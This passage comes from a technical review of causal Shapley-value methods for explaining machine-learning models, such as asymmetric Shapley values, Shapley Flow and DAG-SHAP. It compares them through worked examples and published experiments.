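Heskes and colleagues object to the third row, as they do to conditional values, because obesity gets 5 even if it has no effect on sleep apnea. The ordering is also the same whether the two features share a hidden cause or influence each other, because both cases leave them unranked. The objection is sound if the credit is meant to measure the effect of an intervention. But Frye and colleagues define credit by what each feature adds to the expected prediction, and obesity does add information about apnea.

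The first row partly addresses the complaint from Wang and colleagues that a feature loses credit to its own effects. Season keeps its 10 if the analyst adds feeling temperature or any other variable downstream of season. The downstream features lose credit instead. On a day when the temperature is exactly normal for the season, season gets all 10 and temperature gets 0, even though temperature is the only feature the model uses.

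### Income, admissions and seizures

Frye and colleagues first tried the causes-first approach on their census model of income. They placed four features (age, sex, native country and race) before the other eight, which included education, marital status and occupation, and allowed any order within each group. One in 495 possible orders meets this condition.

They reported global values, which average the credit over many people. Each person's credit explains the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the global values add up to how often one would be right by drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities, minus how often one would be right without using any features. About 76 percent of the people in the data fall in one income class, so guessing in those proportions, without using any features, is right about 64 percent of the time. The network was right 84.7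 percent of the time when it chose the likelier class, so the global values of the twelve features could add up to roughly 20 percentage points at most.

With marginal values, marital status got more credit than relationship. With conditional values the two were equal, because they are so closely correlated. Sex had a relatively small conditional value, but with the causes-first order it had the largest value of any feature, about 3 points of accuracy. Frye and colleagues conclude that sex predicts enough of the variation in marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours to be a strong predictor of income on its own. Sex and relationship are partly linked by definition, since "husband" is one of the values of the relationship feature. We also can't conclude from the 3 points that the network uses sex as an input, because it could ignore that input entirely and recover sex from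 the other features.

A fairness audit often has to measure only part of a feature's influence. In university admissions, for example, women and men may apply to different departments, and some departments are more competitive. An auditor who accepts department choice as a legitimate influence wants to know whether gender matters in any other way. Frye and colleagues therefore always added department before gender, a version of the effects-first approach, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

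They tested this on two artificial data sets. In both, half the applicants are women, women and men have the same distribution of test scores, and 80 percent of women but only 20 percent of men apply to department 1. In the fair data, admission depends only on test score and department. In the unfair data, it also depends on whether the applicant has a referral, which two-thirds of men and one-third of women do. The data set doesn't record referrals. The admission rates are similar, at 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women in the fair data, and 64 and 36 percent in the unfair data.

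A small neural network trained on each data set reached about 73 percent accuracy. Ordinary Shapley values for gender would generally differ from zero for both data sets, so they could not show which one was unfair. The asymmetric value for gender was practically zero for the fair data and clearly above zero for the unfair data, even though the network was not given the referrals.

The appendix contains a slip that matters to anyone who tries to reproduce the numbers. It gives the probability of admission in the fair data as

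$$P(Y=1\mid x_2, x_3) = \text{sigmoid}(x_2 + 2x_3 - 1)$$

where $x_2$ is the test score, $x_3$ is the department, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. This formula admits about 70 percent of applicants to department 1 and 30 percent of applicants to department 0. Since most women apply to department 1, it gives women the 62 percent admission rate that the main text gives to men. Changing the formula to $\text{sigmoid}(x_2 - 2x_3 + 1)$ would put this right. The test itself is unaffected, because gender adds nothing once the department is known under either formula.

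The artificial data leave out a case in which the test would give a false alarm. Suppose some unrecorded trait, such as work experience, affects both which department people choose and whether they get in. Department is then a collider, meaning that gender and experience both affect it. Among applicants to the same department, women and men will tend to differ in experience, so gender will help predict admission. Gender will therefore get credit even if it affects admission only through the choice of department.

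The third experiment used one-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain, each with 178 time steps. Because seizures usually last between 30 and 120 seconds, a seizure is either under way for the whole recording or absent from it. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, distinguished the two cases with 98.3 percent accuracy. Asymmetric Shapley values add the time steps only in chronological order. The credit they assigned per time step fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

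Frye and colleagues call the asymmetric explanation sparser and closer to the sequential nature of the data. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper did not find this strong evidence that the method suits time series, and would have liked to see how the credit relates to when individual seizures occur. One-second recordings can't show that. Another reason for doubt is that the recordings are arbitrary snapshots, so the early steps get the credit only because they come first. If the recording had begun half a second later, a different stretch of the same signal would have got it. The two explanations also differ in more than their treatment of order, because the ordinary values used the marginal value function and the asymmetric ones used the conditional function.

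The same data gave a better result for choosing which features to keep. If a group of features $U$ always comes before all the others, the global credits of its members add up to

$$\sum_{i\in U}\Phi_i = A(U) - A(\emptyset)$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the global value of feature $i$ and $A(U)$ is the model's accuracy when only the features in $U$ are known. In principle this equals the accuracy of a new model trained on $U$ alone. Frye and colleagues checked this by training separate networks on the first step, the first two steps, and so on, five times for each length. The running total of asymmetric credit followed the accuracy of these networks closely. An analyst could therefore estimate the cost of dropping later measurements without retraining. The check does not show that causes-first credit is the right kind of credit, since the formula holds for any group of features that an analyst chooses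 to put first.

A recent medical study shows why researchers might still want it. Van de Wiel and colleagues predicted how long 845 patients with colorectal cancer would live without a relapse, using gene data, tumour stage, age, sex and the side of the tumour. They measured accuracy by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Their best model scored 0.754 with the gene data and 0.731 without it, which makes the genes look almost irrelevant.

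Conditional Shapley values split the score into 0.130 for genes and 0.091 for tumour stage. Requiring genes to come before stage raised the value for genes to 0.173 and lowered the value for stage to 0.062. More than half of the increase for genes came from one derived feature, a summary of the gene data that the researchers had built to predict tumour stage. This is expected if the method works as intended, because that feature overlaps most with stage.

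Van de Wiel and colleagues decided against causal Shapley values because they would have had to specify whether the correlations between genes and features such as age come from mutual influence or from a hidden common cause. Clinical researchers often don't know which it is. They also warn readers not to interpret the asymmetric values causally without further assumptions.

### When coming first costs a feature credit

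Frye and colleagues explain the census results by saying that features placed first get at least as much credit as before. This is true if the features are redundant, because the first one added gets the credit for the information they share. It can be false if the features are informative only in combination.

Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. Let the features be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 when either feature alone is known. For an input with output 0, the four values of $v$ are therefore

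$$v(\emptyset) = v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 0$$

The first feature added gets 0 and the second gets −1/2, so averaging over both orders gives each feature −1/4. If someone then draws an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the data and the model stay the same, but the arrow allows only the order with $X_1$ first. The values change to 0 for $X_1$ and −1/2 for $X_2$. For an output of 1, they change from 1/4 each to 0 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$.

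To see what happens with a real link, Heskes and colleagues let the two features agree with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, so that $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the arrow. For the input where both are 0, the values are

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, both orders | $-\tfrac{1}{4}(1-\varepsilon)$ | $-\tfrac{1}{4}(1-\varepsilon)$ |
| Causal, both orders | $-\tfrac{1}{4}$ | $-\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon$ |
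| Asymmetric, $X_1$ first | $0$ | $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon)$ |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the conditional and causal values for each feature both approach −1/4, their value when the features are independent, but the asymmetric values don't. The same discontinuity appeared in simulations that trained 100 neural networks for each strength, each on 100 data points.

Refusing to rank two independent features doesn't remove the jump, which then happens as soon as the analyst detects a link between them, however weak, and decides to rank them. Frye and colleagues advise users to include only causal knowledge that a domain expert has verified, which protects against false arrows but not against weak true ones. A better defence of the method is that 0 is the correct value under a causes-first order, because knowing $X_1$ alone gives no information about the output, although 0 isn't a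 good measure of how much $X_1$ matters.

The bike example has no such jump. As the slope between season and temperature shrinks from 0.5 to 0, the values approach 0 and 30 whether we add season first or average over both orders. The XOR example differs because its function can't be written as a sum of separate effects of its two features.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) study this problem in detail in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. Root-cause analysis, an obvious use for a causes-first order, means tracing a fault back to where it began, for instance from a slow mobile connection to a base station's configuration. Kelen and colleagues measure a feature's importance by how much of the variance in the outcome it explains when it is added.

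In one of their examples, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is

$$T = (2X_1 + 2X_2)^2 = 4X_1^2 + 8X_1X_2 + 4X_2^2$$

The two features play identical roles. The sum $2X_1 + 2X_2$ has variance 8, and the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ has variance $2s^4$, so the variance of $T$ is $2\times 8^2 = 128$. Suppose $X_1$ comes first. The middle term averages to zero and the last term averages to 4, so the best prediction from $X_1$ alone is

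$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid X_1] = 4X_1^2 + 4$$

The credit of $X_1$ is the variance of this prediction, $16 \times 2 = 32$. Adding $X_2$ makes the prediction perfect, so $X_2$ gets the remaining 96. Although the two features play the same role in the model, $X_2$ gets three times as much credit as $X_1$ because the feature added second gets all 64 units of variance from the product $8X_1X_2$. Averaging over both orders would give each feature 64.

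To address the objection that independent features should stay unranked, Kelen and colleagues also give a version in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$. Let $X_2 = X_1 + 2Y$, where $Y$ is independent noise with variance 1, and let $T = (X_1 + X_2)^2$. Then $T = (2X_1 + 2Y)^2$, so the root cause $X_1$ again gets 32 and its effect $X_2$ gets 96.

The causes-first order isn't really the reason for that result, though. In this version $X_2$ alone explains 103.68 of the variance, so $X_1$ adds only 24.32 if it comes second. Averaging over both orders would give $X_1$ about 28, less than the 32 it gets by coming first. The order therefore moves credit towards the root cause here, as it should, but only slightly, whereas in the XOR case it moves credit away from the root cause. The direction depends on whether the two features mostly repeat each other's information or mostly complement it.

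Both can happen in the same data. Kelen and colleagues analyzed violent crime in 2,215 American communities. The share of the population aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58 percent of the variance in crime rates, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.22 percent. Together they explained 22.70 percent, more than the sum of the two, even though they are highly correlated and would be expected to overlap a lot. If age is added first, marriage is credited with about 15 percent, well above the 9.22 percent it explains by itself.

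To fix this, Kelen and colleagues explain a generalized additive model, which predicts the outcome as a sum of separate functions of each feature. The best such model for the worked example is $4X_1^2 + 4X_2^2$. Each feature then gets 32 in either order, and they report the unexplained 64 separately as the contribution of the interaction. They prove that independent features get the same credit in either order under such a model. They also prove that two dependent features can't explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, provided that their terms in the model don't vary in opposite directions. For the two features in the crime data, the joint figure fell from 22.70 to 10.83 percent.

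The proviso matters in a case that they construct themselves. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent with variance 1, and let

$$X_1 = 0.1A + B, \qquad X_2 = 0.1A - B, \qquad T = A$$

Each feature consists almost entirely of the noise $B$, so the first one added explains only about 1 percent of the variance. The noise cancels in the sum $5X_1 + 5X_2 = A$, so the second one added gets the other 99 percent. This model is linear, and therefore additive. Kelen and colleagues found no such case in their real data.

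With this remedy, the analyst must also give up the original model or explain a weaker one in its place. The unexplained share of the variance rose only slightly for the crime data, from 38.0 to 40.6 percent, but for air pollution in five Chinese cities it rose from 62.5 to 83.3 percent.

Kelen and colleagues also tested the method on root-cause analysis, its intended use, with 19 million records from a mobile network. They sorted 78 measurements into ten groups, let features interact freely within each group, and had experts draw the causal graph between groups. Using all the features reduced the unexplained variance in download speed from 93.35 to 41.28, and interactions between groups accounted for only 2.80 of that reduction. The additive and unrestricted models gave similar credit to most groups. Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values generally work well for root-cause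 analysis, but that analysts should check for interactions first.

### When the outcome causes the features

In all of these examples, the features come before the outcome that the model predicts. In diagnosis, the order is often reversed, because the disease causes the test results. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast both raise glucose but are unrelated to each other. Conditional Shapley values still count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because it could also explain a high reading. Causal Shapley values do the same, because the model itself has learned to correct for breakfast.

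With the causes-first order, carbohydrates come before glucose. They say nothing about diabetes until the glucose reading is known, so they get no credit, and glucose gets all of it. Of the four existing causal methods that Martin and Haufe compared on this example, this was the only one that credited glucose and not breakfast. (They applied it to the best possible prediction of the disease, not to a particular trained model.)

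They object, however, to how it treats chains. If $X$ affects $M$ and $M$ affects the outcome, $X$ comes first and gets credit for everything it reveals about the outcome. If the outcome affects $M$ and $M$ affects $X$, $M$ comes first, so $X$ reveals nothing further and gets zero, even if it predicts the outcome well by itself. Suppose a disease raises the level of an enzyme, and the enzyme causes a rash. A doctor who already has the enzyme level learns nothing more about the disease from the rash, so zero is a fair answer for that doctor. A doctor who can't measure the enzyme would want to know how much the rash reveals alone, but the causes-first order can't show this because it never adds the rash before the enzyme.

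## Shapley Flow: giving credit to the arrows of the graph

In the bike example, marginal Shapley values give season 0 of the 30 extra rentals, causal Shapley values give it 5, and asymmetric Shapley values give it 10. Each method has only one number to cover both season's direct effect and its effect through temperature. Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead, so it can show a feature's direct and indirect effects separately. Wang and colleagues add the model's output to the graph as a final node, with an arrow from each input feature.

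### Arrows as channels

The explanation compares the foreground sample $x$, which is the case to be explained, with the background sample $x'$, a reference case such as a typical patient. The credit has to account for $f(x) - f(x')$. To compare with the whole population instead, an analyst can repeat the calculation for many background samples and average the results.

Each arrow sends the current value of one variable to another. Every variable starts at its background value and recalculates when an incoming arrow sends a new input. If an arrow is removed, the variable at its end keeps using the old input. Without the arrow from season to temperature, for example, temperature behaves as if the season had not changed, though the model may still receive the new season directly. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*,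 describe this as a memory slot for each direct cause, which keeps the last value received until a new one replaces it.

This requires the graph to determine every value exactly, but features are rarely exact functions of their causes. In the bike example, the temperature is 3, but the season predicts 1. Wang and colleagues give each feature a noise node to account for what its causes don't explain. For a continuous feature, the noise is the actual value minus the predicted one, here 2. For a categorical feature, it is a random number between 0 and 1. If the fitted graph predicts "no" with probability 0.3 and "yes" with probability 0.7, a number below 0.3 produces "no". When the observed value is "no", the number could be anywhere between 0 and 0.3, so Wang and colleagues draw it several times from that range and average the resulting credit.

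In the bike example, with a background of $(0, 0)$, the season goes from 0 to 2 and temperature goes from 0 to 3. The change in season raises temperature by 1, and temperature's noise, which goes from 0 to 2, raises it by another 2. Each degree adds 10 bikes.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season to temperature | 10 |
| Noise to temperature | 20 |
| Season to model | 0 |
| Temperature to model | 30 |

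The arrows into temperature carry a total of 30 bikes, and the arrow out of it also carries 30. If we score each feature by adding up the credit on its outgoing arrows, season gets 10 and temperature gets 30. These scores add up to 40 instead of 30 because season's 10 bikes pass through temperature and count for both features.

### Explanation boundaries and the four axioms

An explanation boundary is a cut that divides the nodes into a data side $D$, which contains all the sources, and a model side $F$, which contains the output. Arrows may cross from $D$ to $F$ but not back. Everything in $F$ then counts as one large model, and the arrows that cross the cut are its inputs.

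The bike graph has two boundaries. If only the output is on the model side, the arrows that cross the boundary are season to output, with a credit of 0, and temperature to output, with a credit of 30. These credits are the marginal Shapley values. If temperature is also on the model side, the crossing arrows are season to temperature, with a credit of 10, noise to temperature, with 20, and season to output, with 0. The asymmetric values are therefore 10 for season and 20 for the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about such values may be explaining different models, one of which includes the process that produces the temperature.

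Their axioms have to hold for every boundary at once. Efficiency requires the arrows that cross any boundary to account for the whole change:

$$\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{cut}(D,F)} \phi(e) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Linearity means the same as it does for ordinary Shapley values, and the dummy axiom gives zero credit to an arrow that never changes the output. The new axiom, boundary consistency, requires an arrow that crosses two different boundaries to get the same credit under both.

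Efficiency and boundary consistency imply that the credit flowing into a node equals the credit flowing out. Moving a node from the model side of the cut to the data side replaces its incoming arrows with its outgoing ones and leaves the rest of the cut unchanged. Efficiency fixes the total credit across the cut, and boundary consistency fixes the credit of every other arrow, so the node's incoming and outgoing arrows must carry the same total credit.

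Boundary consistency also limits the order in which arrows can pass on their values. Some averaging over orders is unavoidable. If a model returns 1 when either of two features is 1, and both go from 0 to 1, removing one arrow at a time doesn't change the output, so both features would get zero credit. But averaging over every possible order can break consistency. Suppose a feature $A$ copies a source $S$, features $B$ and $C$ both copy $A$, and the model returns 1 only if a separate source $G$ is 1 and $B$ and $C$ differ. All five go from 0 to 1. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all on the model side, $B$ and $C$ always change together and the output stays at 0, so the arrow from $G$ gets no credit. If $A$ is on the data side, its new value could reach $B$ first, and the new value of $G$ could reach the model before $C$ changes. The arrow from $G$ would then raise the output to 1 and get positive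 credit.

Wang and colleagues construct an abstract game with the same problem. They exclude such orders by allowing only those that are consistent across all boundaries. In these orders, a change that reaches a node travels along all of that node's outgoing arrows to the output before any other change starts.

Only one way of giving credit satisfies the four axioms. The proof adapts the standard one for Shapley values, using artificial games whose value is 1 if the updates begin with a particular list of arrows and 0 otherwise. Only the last arrow on the list can change the value, so every other arrow gets zero credit by the dummy axiom. By efficiency, the last arrow's credit is then the share of admitted orders that begin with the list. Every other game on that boundary is a unique weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its credits too. The second half of the proof shows that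 the algorithm below produces exactly the admitted orders and that its results satisfy the axioms.

The list doesn't include symmetry, and Wang and colleagues say that their use of ordered histories takes its place. More precisely, their version of efficiency does, because it requires the credits to add up to the average final payoff with equal weight on every admitted order. The weights matter in the artificial games, where the final payoff can depend on the order. In a real model every order ends at $f(x)$, so credits computed with unequal weights would add up just as well. The theorem therefore won't persuade anyone who wants to weight the orders differently, as Frye and colleagues do.

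### The depth-first calculation

The algorithm follows one path at a time from the sources to the output:

1. Connect all the sources, including the noise nodes, to a single starting node, and set every variable to its background value.
2. Choose an arrow out of the current node and send the node's value along it. The variable at the end of the arrow recalculates.
3. Continue from that variable in the same way until the path reaches the output. Credit the change in the output to every arrow on the path.
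4. Go back to the most recent node that still has an unused arrow, and follow that arrow next.
5. When no paths are left, start again with the arrows in a different order. Average the credits over all such orders.

Computer scientists call this a depth-first search, because it goes as deep as it can before it turns back. Let $\Pi$ be the set of orders in which such a search can find the paths, and let $\nu$ be the model's output after the search has followed a given list of paths. The credit of a path $p$ is

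$$\tilde\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big[\nu\big(q:\pi(q)\le\pi(p)\big) - \nu\big(q:\pi(q)<\pi(p)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi(p)$ is the position of $p$ in the order $\pi$. The credit of an arrow is the sum over the paths that contain it:

$$\phi(e) = \sum_{p\,\ni\, e}\tilde\phi(p)$$

The bike graph has three paths. The path from season through temperature contributes 10, the path from season straight to the model contributes 0, and the path from noise through temperature contributes 20. The arrow from temperature to the model lies on the first and third paths, so it gets 10 + 20 = 30. Because everything in the example is linear, any order of the paths gives these numbers.

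Order does matter in an example from *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024). Let $x_2$ be a copy of $x_1$, and let the model be $f = x_1x_2$. When $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, so does the output. If the direct arrow goes first, the output stays at $1\times 0 = 0$. The path through $x_2$ then raises it to 1 and gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the direct arrow gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives 1/2 to the direct arrow and 1/2 to each arrow on the indirect path.

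Under Pearl's standard definitions, the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0 here, although the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect changes $x_1$ while $x_2$ keeps its old value, and the natural indirect effect changes $x_2$ while the direct arrow still carries the old $x_1$, so each leaves one factor of the product at 0. Shapley Flow accounts for the whole change by splitting the interaction equally between the two routes. This equal split is a convention, since neither route has any effect without the other.

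### Earlier methods as special cases

If no feature affects any other, each path is a single arrow from a feature to the model. A depth-first search can then find the paths in any order, and the result is the ordinary marginal Shapley value that the standard SHAP software calculates.

When the graph is a tree, Shapley Flow gives the Owen value, which game theorists use for players who belong to groups. Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure form one group and age stands alone. A depth-first search visits age either before or after both blood pressure readings, never between them. This leaves four of the six possible orders, and the Owen value averages over the same four.

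Wang and colleagues state that Shapley Flow and asymmetric Shapley values give the source nodes the same credit, provided that the graph captures all the dependencies among the features. This holds if every other feature is an exact function of the sources, but it can fail when the graph has noise nodes. Suppose $x_2 = x_1 n$, where the noise $n$ averages zero and is independent of $x_1$. The model returns $x_2$, and $x_1$ and $n$ both go from 0 to 1. Shapley Flow treats $x_1$ and $n$ alike and gives each 1/2. Asymmetric Shapley values, computed causes first, add $x_1$ while $n$ is still unknown. The expected output stays at 0, so $x_1$ gets no credit and $x_2$ gets the full 1.

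Conditional Shapley values also fit into the framework, but only with an artificial graph. Wang and colleagues add an imputed copy of every feature and draw arrows from each real feature to all the copies. These arrows describe how the calculation fills in missing values, not how the features affect each other.

### Age, magnesium and the risk of death

The main experiment used a national nutrition survey with 18 demographic and laboratory measurements on each of 9,932 people. Wang and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict survival. They compared the methods on a causal graph that they drew themselves and called an oversimplification. For each method, they sampled 10,000 orders and used the same background person.

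One explanation compares a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. Positive numbers mean a higher predicted risk of death.

| Feature | Background | Foreground | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 40 | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Serum magnesium | 1.37 | 1.19 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Serum protein | 7.6 | 6.5 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

In the conditional values, being 40 rather than 35 lowers this person's predicted risk, although older people in the data die sooner. Wang and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the orders in which magnesium comes before age. People with this magnesium level are on average older than 40, so once magnesium is known, learning the true age lowers both the expected age and the predicted risk. The opposite happened when a 51-year-old was compared with 100 background people whose average age was 50. This person's low blood pressure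 suggested someone younger, so learning the true age raised the predicted risk. Age got 0.23 from the conditional values, but −0.07 from the marginal values and −0.08 from the asymmetric ones.

The conditional calculation correctly reflects that the first person is young for someone with so little magnesium. But a reader who takes −0.26 as the effect of being five years older gets the direction wrong, and a bar chart of conditional values does nothing to prevent this.

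The asymmetric values avoid that mistake, and they give age more credit than the marginal values do because age also raises the predicted risk through blood pressure. However, they give serum protein no credit. The credit (−0.08) goes to a node above it in the graph called "blood protein", which stands for a group of related measurements. Shapley Flow shows both the arrow into serum protein and the arrow out of it, so a reader can see that the model responds to this measurement. Wang and colleagues took the numbers in the "asymmetric" column from the source arrows of Shapley Flow because no public software for asymmetric values existed, so the column isn't an independent comparison. The source arrows' values can differ from the asymmetric values when there are noise nodes and the model is non-linear.

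Separate arrows are most useful when a feature's effects cancel. Wang and colleagues also averaged the credit over 1,000 people in the census income data. The marginal, conditional and asymmetric values ranked the features similarly, but the arrows showed that the direct and indirect effects of age and of sex had opposite signs. No method that gives one number per feature can show this. However, an explanation with arrows is more crowded. For the nutrition data, Wang and colleagues displayed only the ten arrows with the most credit, and they didn't test whether users understand such diagrams better than bar charts.

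### A test with linear models

Wang and colleagues also measured errors on linear models, where the effects can be written down directly. A feature's direct effect is its weight in the model times its change in value. They define its indirect effect as the change in the output when an intervention moves the feature from its background value to its foreground value. They used the nutrition data and a random graph of ten nodes, in which each possible arrow was present with probability one half. The numbers below are mean absolute errors over 1,000 test cases.

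| Method | Direct, nutrition | Direct, random graph | Indirect, nutrition | Indirect, random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last row confirm that the algorithm works as intended, but not that its explanations are right about the world. The "true" indirect effects come from the same assumed graph that Shapley Flow receives as input. If the nutrition graph had an arrow backwards, the "true" effects and Shapley Flow's would be wrong in the same way, and the error would still be zero. The comparison is also uneven, because the other methods give each feature only one number, which can't match two different targets. Asymmetric values, for instance, have no indirect error on source nodes, because there they measure the effect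 of the intervention.

### Dividing credit from the top down

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, also treat arrows as channels, but they don't use the depth-first order. They call their method, recursive Shapley values, a top-down approach. It first divides the total change among the sources, with all later arrows working normally. At each node, it then calculates how much credit the node would have received if only some of its outgoing arrows had passed on its change. Shapley values computed from these amounts divide the node's credit among its outgoing arrows, and the procedure moves down the graph.

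They prove that it alone satisfies four axioms of their own. Three of these, conservation of flow, linearity and zero credit for a redundant arrow, have close counterparts in Shapley Flow. The fourth, flow symmetry, requires equal credit for two arrows out of the same node if they are interchangeable in their effect on that node's credit.

On linear models, and on the product $x_1x_2$, the two methods agree. They can differ when a node has several causes and several effects. Let $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$, let $x_4$ and $x_5$ both copy $x_3$, and let the model be

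$$f = x_4^2\,x_5$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ each go from 0 to 1, $x_3$ goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 8. In the recursive method, updating only one of the arrows out of $x_3$ leaves the output at 0, because the other factor is still 0. Flow symmetry therefore gives each arrow a credit of 4.

In Shapley Flow the change reaches $x_3$ in two steps, one from each cause. The first step raises the output from 0 to 1, and the two arrows share that equally. The second raises it from 1 to 8. If $x_4$ changes first, it adds 3 and $x_5$ adds 4. If $x_5$ changes first, it adds 1 and $x_4$ adds 6. The totals are

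$$\phi(x_3\to x_4) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(3+6) = 5, \qquad \phi(x_3\to x_5) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(4+1) = 3$$

so Shapley Flow violates flow symmetry. If the graph began at $x_3$ and left out its two causes, Shapley Flow would also give 4 and 4. Boundary consistency protects an arrow's credit from extra detail further down the graph, but not from extra detail further up. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the analyst regards the change in $x_3$ as one event or as two. In any case, each method is the unique solution to a plausible set of axioms, so uniqueness can't decide between them.

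### What a feature inherits and what it adds

Janzing and colleagues question whether a feature's outgoing arrows are the right measure of its contribution. In their example, a train leaves late because it waited for a delayed train. It may then hold up many later trains, but it inherited most of its delay. They propose measuring a train's intrinsic contribution by comparing what happened with a case in which the train adds no delay of its own.

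To do this, they substitute the equations of the graph into one another until the final variable depends only on the noise terms. A term's contribution is the amount by which knowing it reduces the uncertainty about the outcome, averaged over all orders of the noise terms as in an ordinary Shapley value. The measure of uncertainty can be variance or entropy. In the bike example, the model's output is

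$$10\,x_2 = 5\,x_1 + 10\,n$$

where $n$ is temperature's noise. Season's intrinsic contribution to the variance is $25\,\text{Var}(x_1)$ and temperature's is $100\,\text{Var}(n)$. If temperature were an exact function of the season, its contribution would be zero, however much the model relied on it.

Janzing and colleagues show that their measure is a modified Shapley Flow through the arrows from the noise nodes, with uncertainty in place of the output's value. On this view, the flow out of a node equals the flow from its causes plus the node's own contribution. For temperature on the example day, that is 10 plus 20. They don't dispute any of the axioms, but they consider the depth-first order needlessly complicated for their purpose. The noise terms are independent of each other, so they can be taken in any order.

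The split between inherited and added influence depends on more than the causal graph, as one of their examples shows. Let $X$ and the noise $N$ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of $X$ and $N$ is 1. In the other, $Y$ equals $N$. The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is the same in both, and both fit a graph with an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. But $X$ has an intrinsic contribution of half a bit in the first version and none in the second.

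Shapley Flow has the same problem. Suppose a model returns $Y$, and $X$ and $Y$ both go from 0 to 1. In the first version, the noise stays at 0, so the arrow from $X$ gets all the credit. In the second version, the noise goes from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Even unlimited data on $X$ and $Y$ could not show which explanation is right.

### Allowing any causal order of the arrows

Most recently, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that efficiency in Shapley Flow holds only within each cut, so the features' scores don't add up to the change in the prediction. They also objected that only nodes without incoming arrows can contribute anything of their own.

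The first complaint is correct if one scores features by their outgoing arrows. In the bike example, those scores total 40. The second complaint does not account for the noise nodes that Wang and colleagues attach to each feature. Temperature's own influence has a separate arrow, worth 20, and the source arrows do add up to 30.

Sun and colleagues propose a method called DAG-SHAP. When DAG-SHAP adds an arrow, it fixes the value sent along that arrow at the value observed in the case being explained. It adds each arrow once, and averages over every order in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. It doesn't have to finish one path before starting another. In the bike example, the arrow from season to temperature brings the expected output to 10. The arrow from temperature to the model then replaces the expected temperature of 1 with the actual 3, which adds 20. Season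 gets 10 and temperature 20, for a total of 30, as with asymmetric Shapley values.

The freer order has a drawback when features interact. Suppose again that the model is the product $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. The three arrows have three permitted orders, because the direct arrow can come before, between or after the two arrows on the indirect path. As soon as the arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ is added, $x_2$ becomes 1 and the model receives this value. The direct arrow therefore completes the product in two of the three orders and gets 2/3 of the credit, while the arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ gets 1/3.

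If we insert another exact copy between $x_1$ and $x_2$, nothing about the model or the data-generating process really changes, but there are now four orders, and the direct arrow completes the product in three of them. Its credit under DAG-SHAP rises to 3/4, while in Shapley Flow it stays at 1/2. Boundary consistency is meant to prevent this kind of change, but DAG-SHAP gives it up so that scores add up across features. The features' scores stay the same in this example, with 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the copies, so the change matters to readers who want to interpret individual arrows.

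One of the arguments for DAG-SHAP uses a calculation that mixes two baselines. Sun and colleagues let $X_2$ equal $X_1$ plus noise, with $X_1$ and the noise each uniform between 0 and 1, and explain $\max(X_1, X_2)$ for the input $(1, 2)$. They report 3/2 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$, and count the larger share for $X_1$ as an advantage of their method. But they set the output to 0 before adding any arrows, which means that the noise starts at 0, and then average over random noise in the later steps. With a consistent baseline, the two features get equal credit. Each gets 1 if the noise stays at 0 until its turn, or 1/2 if the calculation starts from the model's average output over the population, which is 1.

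Their experiments also share a weakness with the linear test of Wang and colleagues, because the benchmark is built on the same principle as the method being tested. To obtain it, they split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, and applied a causes-first causal Shapley value to the copies. This counts each arrow as a separate player, as DAG-SHAP does. DAG-SHAP came closest to the benchmark. With a neural network, its mean absolute error was 6.84 on artificial data and 0.12 on census data, against 19.80 and 0.21 for the next best method. Sun and colleagues left out Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values because every feature in their data has some influence of its own, but they could have included both methods by adding noise nodes.

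## Whether an explanation of a model should use the causal graph of its inputs

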